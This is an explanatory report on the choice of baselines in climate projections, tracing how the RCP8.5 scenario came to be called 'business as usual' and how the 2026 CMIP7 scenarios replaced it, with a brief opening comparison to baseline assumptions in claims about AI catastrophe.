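# The climate "business as usual" dispute and the choice of baseline in AI risk

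## What scenarios, baselines and forecasts are

A baseline is the future against which analysts measure the effect of an action, or the harm of not acting. For more than a decade, much climate research used a very high emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as its baseline, and often presented it as what would happen without climate policy. Critics objected that a near-worst case was being treated as the expected one. In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for climate models published a new set and judged the emission levels of RCP8.5's successor implausible, as Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues report in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (2026). In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt describes the change as normal updating between rounds of modelling and considers the more dramatic retellings of it to be in bad faith.

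A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. In this report, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems. One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some researchers argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building sufficiently capable systems, meaning that it happens unless somebody prevents it. Any such claim contains a baseline, even if unstated, because it assumes that developers, governments and the public will do some things and not others. If those assumptions are improbable, the claim may be true under them but still be a poor forecast.

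### From assumptions to warming

To make a climate projection, modellers first make assumptions about future population, wealth, technology costs and how well countries will cooperate. They feed these into an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy and the energy system to calculate what energy the world uses and what greenhouse gases it emits. Climate policy is another input, and modellers can tighten it, keep it as it is or leave it out.

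The emissions add to the gases already in the atmosphere. Those gases alter radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers, measured in watts per square metre. A climate model then calculates the warming, in degrees, from the forcing.

The climate scientist Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives figures for every link of this chain in the newest scenarios. The "medium" scenario assumes that present social and economic trends broadly continue, with world population peaking at 10.1 billion around 2080. The integrated assessment model IMAGE, with climate policies frozen as of 2025, converts these assumptions into net emissions of 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, and about 2,800 billion tonnes in total from 2024 to 2100. A simple climate model converts those emissions into warming of 2.9°C above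 the 1850–1900 average by 2100 (5–95% range: 2.2 to 3.9°C).

Hausfather obtained that range by running a single emissions path through 841 versions of the same simple climate model, so it covers uncertainty about how strongly the climate reacts, but not about whether governments will freeze their policies at 2025 levels for the next 75 years. Earlier rounds of climate modelling left out even more. Modelling groups received a fixed path of carbon dioxide concentrations, so the projected temperatures didn't reflect uncertainty about how much of the gas oceans and forests would absorb. In the new round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle start from emissions and calculate the concentrations.

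The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses published climate research for governments. Much of its evidence about the future comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has coordinated common experiments for four decades so that scientists can compare models from different modelling centres. Dingley and colleagues expect more than thirty centres to contribute to the seventh phase, CMIP7. The CMIP7 results will inform an IPCC report that Schmidt expects in 2028 or 2029, although governments have not yet agreed on the timetable.

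Each phase has its own family of scenarios. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) date from the early 2010s and are named for their level of forcing, which in RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) followed later in the decade and added five storylines about society. SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, combines a storyline of "fossil-fuelled development" with the same forcing. The seven CMIP7 scenarios have names such as "high", "medium" and "very low".

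### Four kinds of future

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could go, given stated assumptions. It has no probability unless someone assigns one. The CMIP7 scenario designers assigned no probabilities to their seven scenarios. They judged all seven plausible and allowed that the real future might fall outside the set.

In a no-policy baseline, governments take no measures against the problem after a stated date. The date matters because a world that never had climate policy would have different power stations from one that repealed its climate laws tomorrow. A no-policy baseline is a counterfactual, and it is useful for estimating how much policy achieves in total even if nobody expects it to happen. The CMIP7 designers have nonetheless stopped producing such baselines, and their range of scenarios now starts from existing policies.

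A current-policies baseline keeps the measures already in force and adds no new ones. The "medium" scenario, for example, includes climate policies that governments had officially implemented by 2025, but excludes their pledges under the Paris Agreement and any net-zero target not backed by legislation. Its designers warn that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". Governments may strengthen or abandon their policies, and analysts can measure either change against the medium scenario.

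A best-estimate forecast describes what its author expects to happen, including likely future policies and other responses. Making one requires judgments about elections, prices and public opinion, any of which could be wrong. None of the seven CMIP7 scenarios is a forecast in this sense.

A worst-case scenario is a deliberately extreme but possible future used to test how bad things could get. An engineer deciding the height of a sea wall can use one without thinking it likely. In CMIP7, the worst case is the "high" scenario, in which governments roll back present climate policies and emissions rise as far as the designers consider plausible. Warming in this scenario reaches 3.3°C in 2100, and mistaking it for the current-policies baseline would overstate warming by about 0.4°C. The same mistake with SSP5-8.5 led to a much larger error, since Hausfather puts the gap between that scenario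 and today's current-policy path at roughly 1.7°C.

Regulators also need baselines, and those in the United States have written guidance on choosing one. Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guide for federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The 2003 edition is in force. OMB issued a replacement in November 2023, and agencies began applying it to newly proposed rules in March 2024. In the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), President Trump directed OMB to revoke the new edition and bring back the old one. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, and the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no later change to the circular through June 2026.

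The reversal makes little difference to baselines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft of its replacement and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of what the world would look like without the regulation. Both also encourage agencies to consider how the market will evolve, how outside factors will change the costs and benefits, which other regulations will change and how far firms will comply with existing ones. "No action" here means that one agency does not issue one rule while everyone else continues to act. In the terms above, this baseline is a best-estimate forecast minus a single measure, not a forecast of a world in which no government acts on the problem.

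### How "business as usual" slides between them

The phrase "business as usual" has been used for all of these futures. The IPCC (2014) glossary defines a baseline scenario as one that assumes no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned. But it also treats the term as interchangeable with "no policy scenario", so a reader could take a baseline to include current and planned policies or no climate policies at all. The IPCC noted that much of the literature also uses "baseline scenario" as a synonym for "business as usual", but that the latter phrase had fallen out of favour because the idea is "hard to fathom" over a century of social and economic change. It also warned that baseline scenarios are not predictions.

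Its later definition, reprinted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (2023), is stricter. It defines business as usual as having no policies beyond those now in place, with social and economic development in line with recent trends. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel (IPBES) has a similar definition in its glossary entry *business-as-usual (bau)*, in which the future follows the past and policies do not change.

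Other definitions describe different futures. The American Meteorological Society's *business as usual* assumes that governments, companies and individuals take no action aimed at limiting emissions, which excludes both existing policy and voluntary efforts by firms and households. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, makes the milder assumption of no *further* efforts to cut emissions, but equates the result with RCP8.5, 4.3°C of warming and conditions that "threaten civilization". *Business as usual*, a glossary entry from the climate-risk software company Mitiga Solutions, moves from an ordinary future to an extreme one. It defines the term as continued fossil fuel use with limited climate action, then gives SSP5-8.5 or RCP8.5 as the typical example and recommends the scenario for finding "worst-case exposure".

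None of these definitions is quite a forecast, but the phrase "business as usual" implies one, because in everyday English it means what happens on most days and therefore what a sensible person expects. Technical terms do little to prevent this confusion. Grant and colleagues (2020) complain that much of the literature uses "reference scenario", "baseline" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, and that authors have often equated no-policy baselines with business as usual.

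The shift from scenario to forecast is hard to notice because the number stays the same. For example, one author writes that warming would reach 4.3°C if governments had no climate policies. Another cites the first but writes that it will reach 4.3°C if governments do nothing more. A third writes that the world is heading for 4.3°C. These are three separate claims, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the third. The change would have been immediately obvious if the scenario had included a probability.

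### No policy is not the same as no response

People, firms and markets may do a great deal about a danger even when governments do nothing. An analyst who removes policy from a projection to create a no-policy baseline has to decide separately whether to remove these spontaneous responses too.

An unusually clear example comes from the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), usually called Report 9. The team simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person, placing each in a household and, where it applied, a school or workplace. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. They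 then ran the simulation with no control measures and no changes in people's behaviour. In that simulation, 81% of each population caught the virus, about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and demand for critical care beds peaked at more than thirty times the supply.

Ferguson and colleagues did not expect the scenario behind the figure of 510,000 to happen. They used the word "unlikely" in the sentence that introduces it. Earlier in the report, they had called it "highly likely that there would be significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" even if governments ordered nothing. For example, people who hear that hospitals are filling up cancel dinners and keep elderly relatives at home.

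It was still reasonable to calculate this, because it showed the size of the problem before anyone reacted and gave the team a common baseline for comparing measures. Their most effective mitigation package (isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others) cut projected deaths in Great Britain by about half, to about 255,000. That reduction is not necessarily the number of lives the policy would save, because people might also have protected themselves without it. Suppose, to invent a figure, that frightened people acting on their own would have held British deaths to 400,000, and that the package would still have ended at 255,000. The package then saves 145,000 lives instead of 255,000, only because the baseline is different.

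Public accounts of the scenario blurred the distinction. The World Economic Forum (2020) showed the curve to general readers under the heading "Do nothing" and called it the "worst-case scenario", although it did explain that the scenario involved no interventions and no changes in behaviour. A chart in Report 9 itself also used the label "Do nothing". The phrase doesn't specify who is doing nothing, and most readers would assume it means the government. "Worst case" was also inaccurate. The scenario was too pessimistic about behaviour, but its death figures excluded any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, so a worse outcome was possible in that respect.

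In climate projections, the line between policy and everything else is harder to draw. The CMIP7 designers attributed the implausibility of very high emissions to the falling cost of renewable energy, as well as to the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. A power company might build a solar farm without a mandate, simply because it is the cheapest option. But if subsidies helped make the panels cheap, it is unclear whether that solar farm belongs in a no-policy scenario.

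There is also less reason to expect a strong spontaneous response to climate change than to an epidemic. Staying at home during an outbreak lowers a person's own chance of falling ill that week, while someone who gives up a car bears all the inconvenience for a benefit spread across the planet and over many decades. A baseline that leaves out spontaneous response will therefore exaggerate the harm most where the danger is visible early and precautions protect the people who take them.

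## How RCP8.5 was built and came to be called business as usual

RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, but its emissions are so high only because its designers also assumed a large population and slow progress in clean technology. They picked it because it lay near the top of the published range. The label "business as usual" is two decades older than RCP8.5 and began with the IPCC's first scenarios.

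### The scenarios before it

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, used four emissions pathways, one called "business as usual" and three that included climate policy. Pielke and Ritchie, who are among the main critics of RCP8.5, write in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021) that the business-as-usual scenario had a forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100, with warming of 2.9 to 6.2°C. They trace the habit of using a single baseline partly to American regulation. In 1981 the Reagan administration ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and analysts came to treat the future without the proposed rule as a prediction.

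The IPCC's 1992 scenarios included several versions of business as usual. Scientists disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to the next set, published in 2000 as the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that they should, because policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious a projected impact is and will have to work out their own if scientists don't supply any. Others replied that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an emissions path a century ahead, and that publishing numbers would mislead people into thinking otherwise.

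Schneider lost the argument, and SRES gave no likelihoods. It called a single "business as usual" scenario "neither desirable nor possible", and emphasised four scenarios so that nobody would mistake a middle one for the best guess. Both sides had a point, but Schneider's warning fairly describes what later happened to RCP8.5.

### Choosing four levels of forcing

Until then, energy modellers, climate modellers and impact researchers (who study the effects on crops, coasts and health) had worked in sequence, each group waiting for the previous group's results. This was slow. Work on the SRES scenarios began in 1997, but the IPCC did not assess a fuller set of climate and impact studies based on them until 2007. By then climate modellers were using newer models, so the impact studies no longer matched the latest climate projections.

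In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios and left the job to the research community. According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, the next IPCC report was due in 2013 and climate modellers needed their inputs by 2010. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, by Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, describes how researchers planned to save time. They would first choose a few levels of radiative forcing and give climate modellers one published pathway to each. While the climate models ran, energy modellers would work out which combinations of population, wealth, technology and policy could lead to the same levels.

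*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how the pathways were selected. Published scenarios ranged from about 2.5 watts per square metre in 2100 to between 8 and 9, with a few higher, and the new set had to span that range. The pathways had to be about 2 watts apart so that climate models would give distinguishable results. The designers wanted an even number of pathways, again to avoid an obvious middle. Of the 324 scenarios they reviewed, 37 met the criteria. Moss and colleagues, who also required the data to be available in the right format, count 32. Experts meeting in September 2007 settled on four levels, and the proposal then went through an open review.

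The four pathways came from four modelling teams, in Austria, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe RCP2.6 as a mitigation scenario, RCP4.5 and RCP6 as "medium stabilization scenarios" and RCP8.5 as a very high baseline. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy.

Accounts differ on how carefully anyone checked these pathways for realism. Pielke and Ritchie say that the IPCC selected them without considering whether their social and economic assumptions were plausible. The designers say that the research community made the selection, with the IPCC as a catalyst, and that plausibility was one of the criteria. But they judged plausibility by whether a scenario had already been published and was internally consistent, which was an easy standard to meet and did not ensure that the scenario would still look realistic a decade later.

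### The world inside RCP8.5

The Austrian team, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, built RCP8.5 from a scenario called A2r, which updated a storyline from the 2000 report. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a divided world in which the gap between poor and rich countries barely narrows, and regions trade little energy or technology and rely on their own fuels. World population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Income per person rises slowly to about $20,000 a year (in 2005 dollars), well below the median of other published scenarios.

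Technology also improves slowly. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. After a century at 0.5%, each dollar of output takes 61% as much energy as at the start, compared with 37% at the 1% rate. The slower rate therefore leaves the world using about two-thirds more energy for the same output. Total energy demand in RCP8.5 almost triples.

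The reliance on coal for this energy was a result of the team's model, MESSAGE, which calculates the cheapest energy system that can meet demand, given assumptions about resources and technology costs. The team assumed that the cost of renewables would fall by less than 10% each time installed capacity doubled. Even at exactly 10%, ten doublings, or a thousandfold expansion, would only reduce the cost to about 35% of its starting level. Fossil fuels remain cheaper under these assumptions, so the resulting energy system uses them, including coal converted into liquid fuel as conventional oil becomes scarce.

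In RCP8.5, coal use rises almost tenfold between 2000 and 2100. World population roughly doubles over the same period, so coal use per person rises about fivefold, though Pielke and Ritchie put it at sixfold. Hausfather, counting from 2019, puts total coal use in 2100 at 6.5 times its starting level. Whether anybody should have expected so much coal use is disputed separately. Greenhouse gas emissions triple from their 2000 level, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

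RCP8.5 excludes climate policy but includes air pollution laws, both those in force and those planned up to 2030, and assumes that countries will tighten them further as they grow richer. In the scenario, global emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030. Including these laws is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of climate policy, but it means the scenario leaves out less than the phrase "no action" suggests.

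Riahi and colleagues also used RCP8.5 as a baseline in the proper sense, keeping its storyline and adding limits on emissions until forcing fell to 6, 4.5 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Reaching the lowest target required avoiding 87% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions and improving energy intensity by about 1% a year. That was twice the baseline rate but only about the historical rate, so a world that merely repeated its past progress on efficiency would seem to have changed drastically when measured against RCP8.5. Riahi and colleagues pointed out that a different baseline would have given a different mix of measures and different costs.

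### High in the range, with no probability attached

Van Vuuren and colleagues place the forcing in RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines published at the time. They also found about 40 scenarios with similar forcing, so it was not an isolated result. Hausfather puts its forcing at around the 98th percentile of all published scenarios, including those with climate policy.

A scenario's percentile is its rank among published scenarios, but it is easily mistaken for a probability. If RCP8.5 is at the 90th percentile, nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower forcing. That doesn't mean the world has a one in ten chance of reaching that level of forcing without climate policy, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of possible futures. Modellers publish them to test a policy, compare two models or explore an extreme. If one team published twenty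 more variants of a coal-heavy world, the percentiles would shift without any change in what is likely to happen.

The designers wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four pathways and that nobody should read them as forecasts or absolute bounds. Some published scenarios went higher than RCP8.5, so it is not the worst case, though some people call it that.

For a reader in 2011 who wanted a typical no-policy future, RCP6 was a better choice than RCP8.5. Most no-policy scenarios had emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 (55 to 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), close to the level in RCP6. The model run behind RCP6 did include climate policy, but van Vuuren and colleagues said that it could equally serve as a "medium baseline". Van Vuuren later told Hausfather that the middle of the range was more likely because many different combinations of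 conditions lead to 6 or 7 watts, while reaching 8.5 takes a combination of unusual ones, such as high population growth together with heavy coal use.

### Why climate modellers wanted a high scenario

Climate modellers had good reasons to run RCP8.5 whether or not it was likely. One is that the larger changes it produces are easier to distinguish from natural variation. Temperature and rainfall vary from year to year and decade to decade even when nobody changes the atmosphere. Climate models reproduce this variation, and it can hide a small change caused by greenhouse gases.

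Modellers can reduce the noise by running the same scenario many times and averaging the results. If *S* is the change that a scenario causes, *σ* is the natural variation in a single run and *n* is the number of independent runs, the ratio of signal to noise is *S*√*n*/*σ*. A scenario that causes half as much change therefore needs four times as many runs to show it equally clearly, and each run of a full climate model takes an enormous amount of computing power. Pielke and Ritchie quote the scenario developers as saying that the gap between 8.5 and 2.6 watts gave "a good signal-to-noise ratio for evaluating the climate response". Hausfather adds that strong forcing is particularly useful in attribution studies, which try to separate the effects of human-caused warming from natural variability.

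Another reason is continuity. When a new generation of models projects more warming than the last, modellers want to know whether the difference comes from the models or the emissions. Keeping a similar scenario from one round to the next makes this easier to tell. RCP8.5 resembled the high scenarios in the 2000 report, and its successor kept the same forcing. Pielke and Ritchie accept that this continuity is useful for science, but complain that it preserved an outdated picture of the energy system. Continuity does have this drawback, because a scenario that never changes can't take account of cheaper solar panels.

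High forcing could also result from extra carbon released as the planet warms, an effect that the fixed concentrations used in that round could not fully reflect. When researchers instead gave models the emissions behind RCP8.5, carbon dioxide concentrations were 44 parts per million higher on average, and forcing reached about 8.75 watts per square metre. If these feedbacks are strong, somewhat lower emissions could therefore produce the same forcing. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that exploring the high end was useful for this reason, as long as people said clearly that it was the high end.

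None of these uses needs a forecast. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to study how rainfall changes with each degree of warming even if the scenario never happens. But a researcher who uses it to estimate how much flooding a city should expect in 2080 must also say how likely the scenario is.

### How the label spread

Riahi and colleagues themselves called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario", though some versions of the critics' story attribute the phrase "business as usual" to outsiders. They meant that it was at the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, as the rest of their paper makes clear. But other people repeated "business as usual scenario" without the qualification. Riahi told Hausfather in 2019 that he wished he had "been clearer with what I meant". Van Vuuren said more bluntly that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario".

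The two 2011 papers came out eight days apart in the same journal, and Riahi was an author of both. One warned against attaching likelihoods to the scenarios, while the other described RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

The mix of scenarios in the RCPs made it easier to misread RCP8.5 as business as usual. None of the scenarios in the 2000 report included climate policy, so no single one could stand for inaction. The RCPs had one no-policy scenario and three with climate policy, as did the IPCC's 1990 set, in which the no-policy scenario was called "business as usual". Anyone who wanted to compare the world with and without climate policy would naturally choose RCP8.5 and one of the lower pathways.

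Moss and colleagues had warned against treating RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways. Different teams produced the pathways, using different models and different assumptions about population, technology and land. The gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 therefore reflects these differences as well as the effect of climate policy. To isolate the effect of policy, an analyst has to change only the policy and keep the model and other assumptions fixed, as Riahi and colleagues did.

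The warning was easy to miss because each group of researchers received only part of the data. Energy modellers knew about the 12 billion people and the tenfold growth in coal. Climate modellers downloaded emissions, concentrations and land use, but the designers had deliberately left out the social and economic figures. The climate modellers then gave impact researchers projected temperatures and rainfall. A hydrologist could use RCP8.5 for years without learning how much coal burning it assumed. Glen Peters, research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Hausfather that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" understood why the pathways had been developed.

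Moss and colleagues had planned to join socioeconomic storylines to the climate results in time for the 2013 report, but these storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, did not appear in full until 2017. In the meantime, researchers who needed a no-policy future had few existing climate model runs to use other than those for RCP8.5, the only one of the four pathways that came from a scenario without climate policy.

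Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, give a similar explanation: competing demands from different disciplines led people to confuse exploratory scenarios with ones meant to guide policy. In their 2021 article they put more of the blame on the IPCC, which they say labelled RCP8.5 as the only business-as-usual scenario. Hausfather describes the mistake as a breakdown in communication between energy and climate modellers. The IPCC's record is mixed, since it said in its 2014 glossary that the phrase "business as usual" had fallen out of favour. The breakdown in communication seems to explain better how the error spread so widely, because it doesn't require anyone to have intended it, though it doesn't excuse the people who repeated the label without checking the source.

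It is hard to say exactly how common the label became. Hausfather writes that "hundreds of different papers" used it after the IPCC's 2013–14 report, but he gives no method for the count and no total to compare it with. His figure supports the claim that the label was widespread, but not that most papers on RCP8.5 mislabeled the scenario. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog, says most studies of climate effects contrast a high-end scenario with a low-end one because a wider gap makes the effect clearer. Readers could then interpret a contrast chosen for its statistical power as a choice between acting and not acting.

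The label also reached business and the press. *Risky Business*, an American report on the economic costs of climate change, was backed by Michael Bloomberg, Henry Paulson and Tom Steyer. It called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory", according to a hostile account reposted by Heins in *Climate Cooking*. A surge of studies and articles before the 2015 Paris climate conference warned of a dismal future without strong policy. *A closer look at scenario RCP8.5* (Kummer, 2015), a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, traced these warnings to RCP8.5 and objected that the scenario was a useful worst case but not business as usual.

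The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group that advises on regional climate, briefly and correctly described RCP8.5 as a scenario that "projects high emissions". That wording would not lead a planner to think that high emissions were the expected result of carrying on as before. The same briefing cited International Energy Agency projections as a sign of a more plausible path.

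In 2022 the IPCC advised against presenting scenarios such as RCP8.5 as business as usual. The third volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, which covers ways of cutting emissions, says on page 386 that these high-end scenarios can be very useful for exploring high-end risks. But it adds, in a passage that Climate Matters quotes, that they are not typical of business as usual and that nobody should describe them that way. Riahi was the chapter's first-listed author, and Van Vuuren and Peters were co-authors.

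## Whether RCP8.5 was ever a realistic future without climate policy

The IPCC's 2022 advice addressed the "business as usual" label but left open whether a world without climate policy could have followed RCP8.5. Observed emissions alone can't settle this, because the scenario assumes no climate policy and the real world has had some. Emissions below RCP8.5 could mean that the scenario was unrealistic or that the policies worked. Much of the argument has therefore been about the scenario's assumptions, especially those about coal use.

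### The coal critique

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published a paper questioning the "return to coal" in RCP8.5. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), they argued that coal use would have to grow fivefold by the end of the century, which was unprecedented and "exceptionally unlikely". They also doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal.

Coal use has grown more slowly than RCP8.5 would require at a steady rate. The clean-energy analyst Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* (2026), puts the required increase in coal use at about sevenfold between 2015 and 2100. Steady growth to that level would be 2.3% a year, which would have raised coal use by about a quarter in the first decade. It actually rose by less than 10%. Glen Peters made the same point about coal use per person, asking whether it could rise fivefold after staying flat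 for more than 50 years.

The objection about quantity is weaker than it sounds, because "reserves" are only the known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. "Resources" also include undiscovered deposits and those that are too expensive to extract today. If prices rise, some resources become reserves. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which set out the new climate scenarios, cites an estimate that burning all proven fossil fuel reserves would release 2,866 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Adding probable reserves raises the total to 8,032 billion tonnes.

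*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke 2026) gives fossil fuel emissions of 7,380 billion tonnes by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. That is more than two and a half times what the proven reserves would release, but less than the larger total. These figures combine coal with oil and gas, so they don't show whether there is enough coal. They suggest that the scenario would need much higher prices or better mining technology, which makes it unlikely but not physically impossible. The new "high" scenario also burns more than the proven reserves, so anyone who rejects RCP8.5 for that reason alone would have to reject its replacement too.

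A better criticism is about why the models projected so much coal use. In 2020 Liebreich debated the scenario on a podcast with Nico Bauer, a modeller at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Liebreich came away with the explanation that the models assumed the economy would keep growing while oil and gas ran out, and that transport could then run only on liquid fuel made from coal. By 2020 electric cars were selling and the coal-to-liquids industry had stopped growing. Electric cars are a reason to doubt the scenario however much coal is in the ground. But this was much easier to see in 2020 than in 2011, when hardly any electric cars were on the road.

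### The comparison with energy projections

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters published a comment in *Nature* urging researchers to stop treating the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. They compared RCP8.5 and other scenarios with projections from the International Energy Agency, in which fossil fuel emissions were closer to RCP4.5 or RCP6 than to RCP8.5. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reproduced their chart of this comparison in *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021). Hausfather and Peters concluded that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

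They were not arguing for less climate policy. Scientific American reported that one of their concerns was that unreasonable scenarios could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look harder to reach than they are, because stopping at 2°C seems hopeless to people who believe the world is heading for 5°C.

The comparison is strong evidence that RCP8.5 was a poor best-estimate forecast in 2020. It is weaker evidence about a world without climate policy, because the IEA's projections already include such policies. Emissions without them should be higher than the IEA projects, but the comparison doesn't show how much higher.

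The label also stayed in use after the comment. In 2021 Chris Field, a former IPCC working group co-chair, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the "business-as-usual" description of RCP8.5 "remains 100% accurate". Pielke (2026) quotes them at the top of his post *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*.

### The dispute over cumulative emissions

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020. They found that it matched the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, closer than the other three pathways, and argued that it was still useful for planning to mid-century.

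Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were running closer to the lower pathways, and that the total matched RCP8.5 only because emissions from land use, such as deforestation, made up the difference. To extend the match to 2050, Schwalm and colleagues had to assume future land-use emissions that diverged from those in both the RCPs and the newer SSPs. Liebreich, who calls the result "a statistical trick", says that a one-off correction to the land-use figures hid the slowdown in energy emissions.

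In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy argued that a climate model needs the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as an input, regardless of whether it came from a power station or a cleared forest. For the same reason, they considered errors in the scenario's social and economic assumptions irrelevant.

They are right about the physics. But the source of the emissions matters a great deal for predicting what comes next, and a matching total can hide a growing gap. As an invented example, suppose a scenario's emissions climb steadily from 40 to 50 billion tonnes a year over a decade, while real emissions stay at 45 billion. Both add up to 450 billion tonnes, but by the end of the decade the scenario's emissions are 5 billion tonnes a year too high and still climbing.

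Scenarios also take a long time to diverge. In Hausfather's analysis of the new set, warming passes 2°C around 2050 if governments freeze their policies and in the 2040s if they roll them back. The gap is much wider for 3°C, which warming passes around 2110 with frozen policies and in the 2080s with rollbacks. Schwalm and colleagues therefore had a reasonable case that planners looking only as far as 2050 could use RCP8.5 without serious error. For the same reason, fifteen years of agreement between RCP8.5 and actual emissions is poor evidence that the scenario will be accurate in 2100.

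McSweeney and colleagues report that global emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

Burgess and colleagues argued in 2021 that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had projected too much economic growth as well as too many emissions. This matters because carbon dioxide emissions from energy are the product of four quantities:

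emissions = population × income per person × energy used per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Climate policy acts mainly on the last two. Suppose, for illustration, that the modellers assumed income per person would grow by 2% a year, but it grows by 1.5%. After fifteen years, emissions will be about 7% below the projection, even without any climate laws or solar panels. Whatever part of the shortfall slower growth explains is an error in the scenario, not an effect of climate policy.

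In 2022, Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie sorted through more than a thousand scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's 2014 report. Those they judged plausible had a median forcing of about 3.4 watts per square metre in 2100, and the highest were near 6. However, the database includes scenarios with climate policy, so the median describes where the world might go with policy rather than without it.

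### The 2026 scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, after two rounds of consultation and a public review. They wrote that the high emission levels of the previous round of scenarios, "quantified by SSP5-8.5", "have become implausible". They attributed this to the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. The paper cites the 2020 comment by Hausfather and Peters in support and does not present a new calculation.

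They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood of occurring, and they call plausibility a subjective judgment. An implausible scenario therefore has a negligible chance of occurring, but Pielke goes further than the definition allows when he says that such scenarios "describe impossible futures".

The phrase "have become" also implies that these emissions were once plausible. Liebreich welcomes the paper but calls this wording a "fig-leaf" for people who kept using the scenario long after they should have stopped.

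The designers also raised the bottom of the range. The lowest of the earlier scenarios had assumed that emissions would start falling quickly in 2020. That did not happen, so every new scenario exceeds 1.5°C at least temporarily. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that the world had ruled out futures at both ends of the range. The paper is therefore only partly a retreat from alarming scenarios.

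Hausfather ran the final version of each scenario through a simple climate model and got the following results.

| Scenario | What happens | Net carbon dioxide in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back policy | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High emissions to mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay frozen at 2025 levels | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
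| Medium-to-low | As medium until 2040, then a gradual decline | −9 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts likely to keep warming below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | −25 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | The fastest cuts the designers consider plausible | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The new high scenario leads to much less warming than its predecessors, which differed little from one another. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the three previous generations through the same model, and their central estimates for 2100 were all between 4.6 and 4.9°C. The central estimate for the new one is 3.3°C. Its upper bound of 4.4°C is close to the earlier central estimates, but warming would reach that level only if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases.

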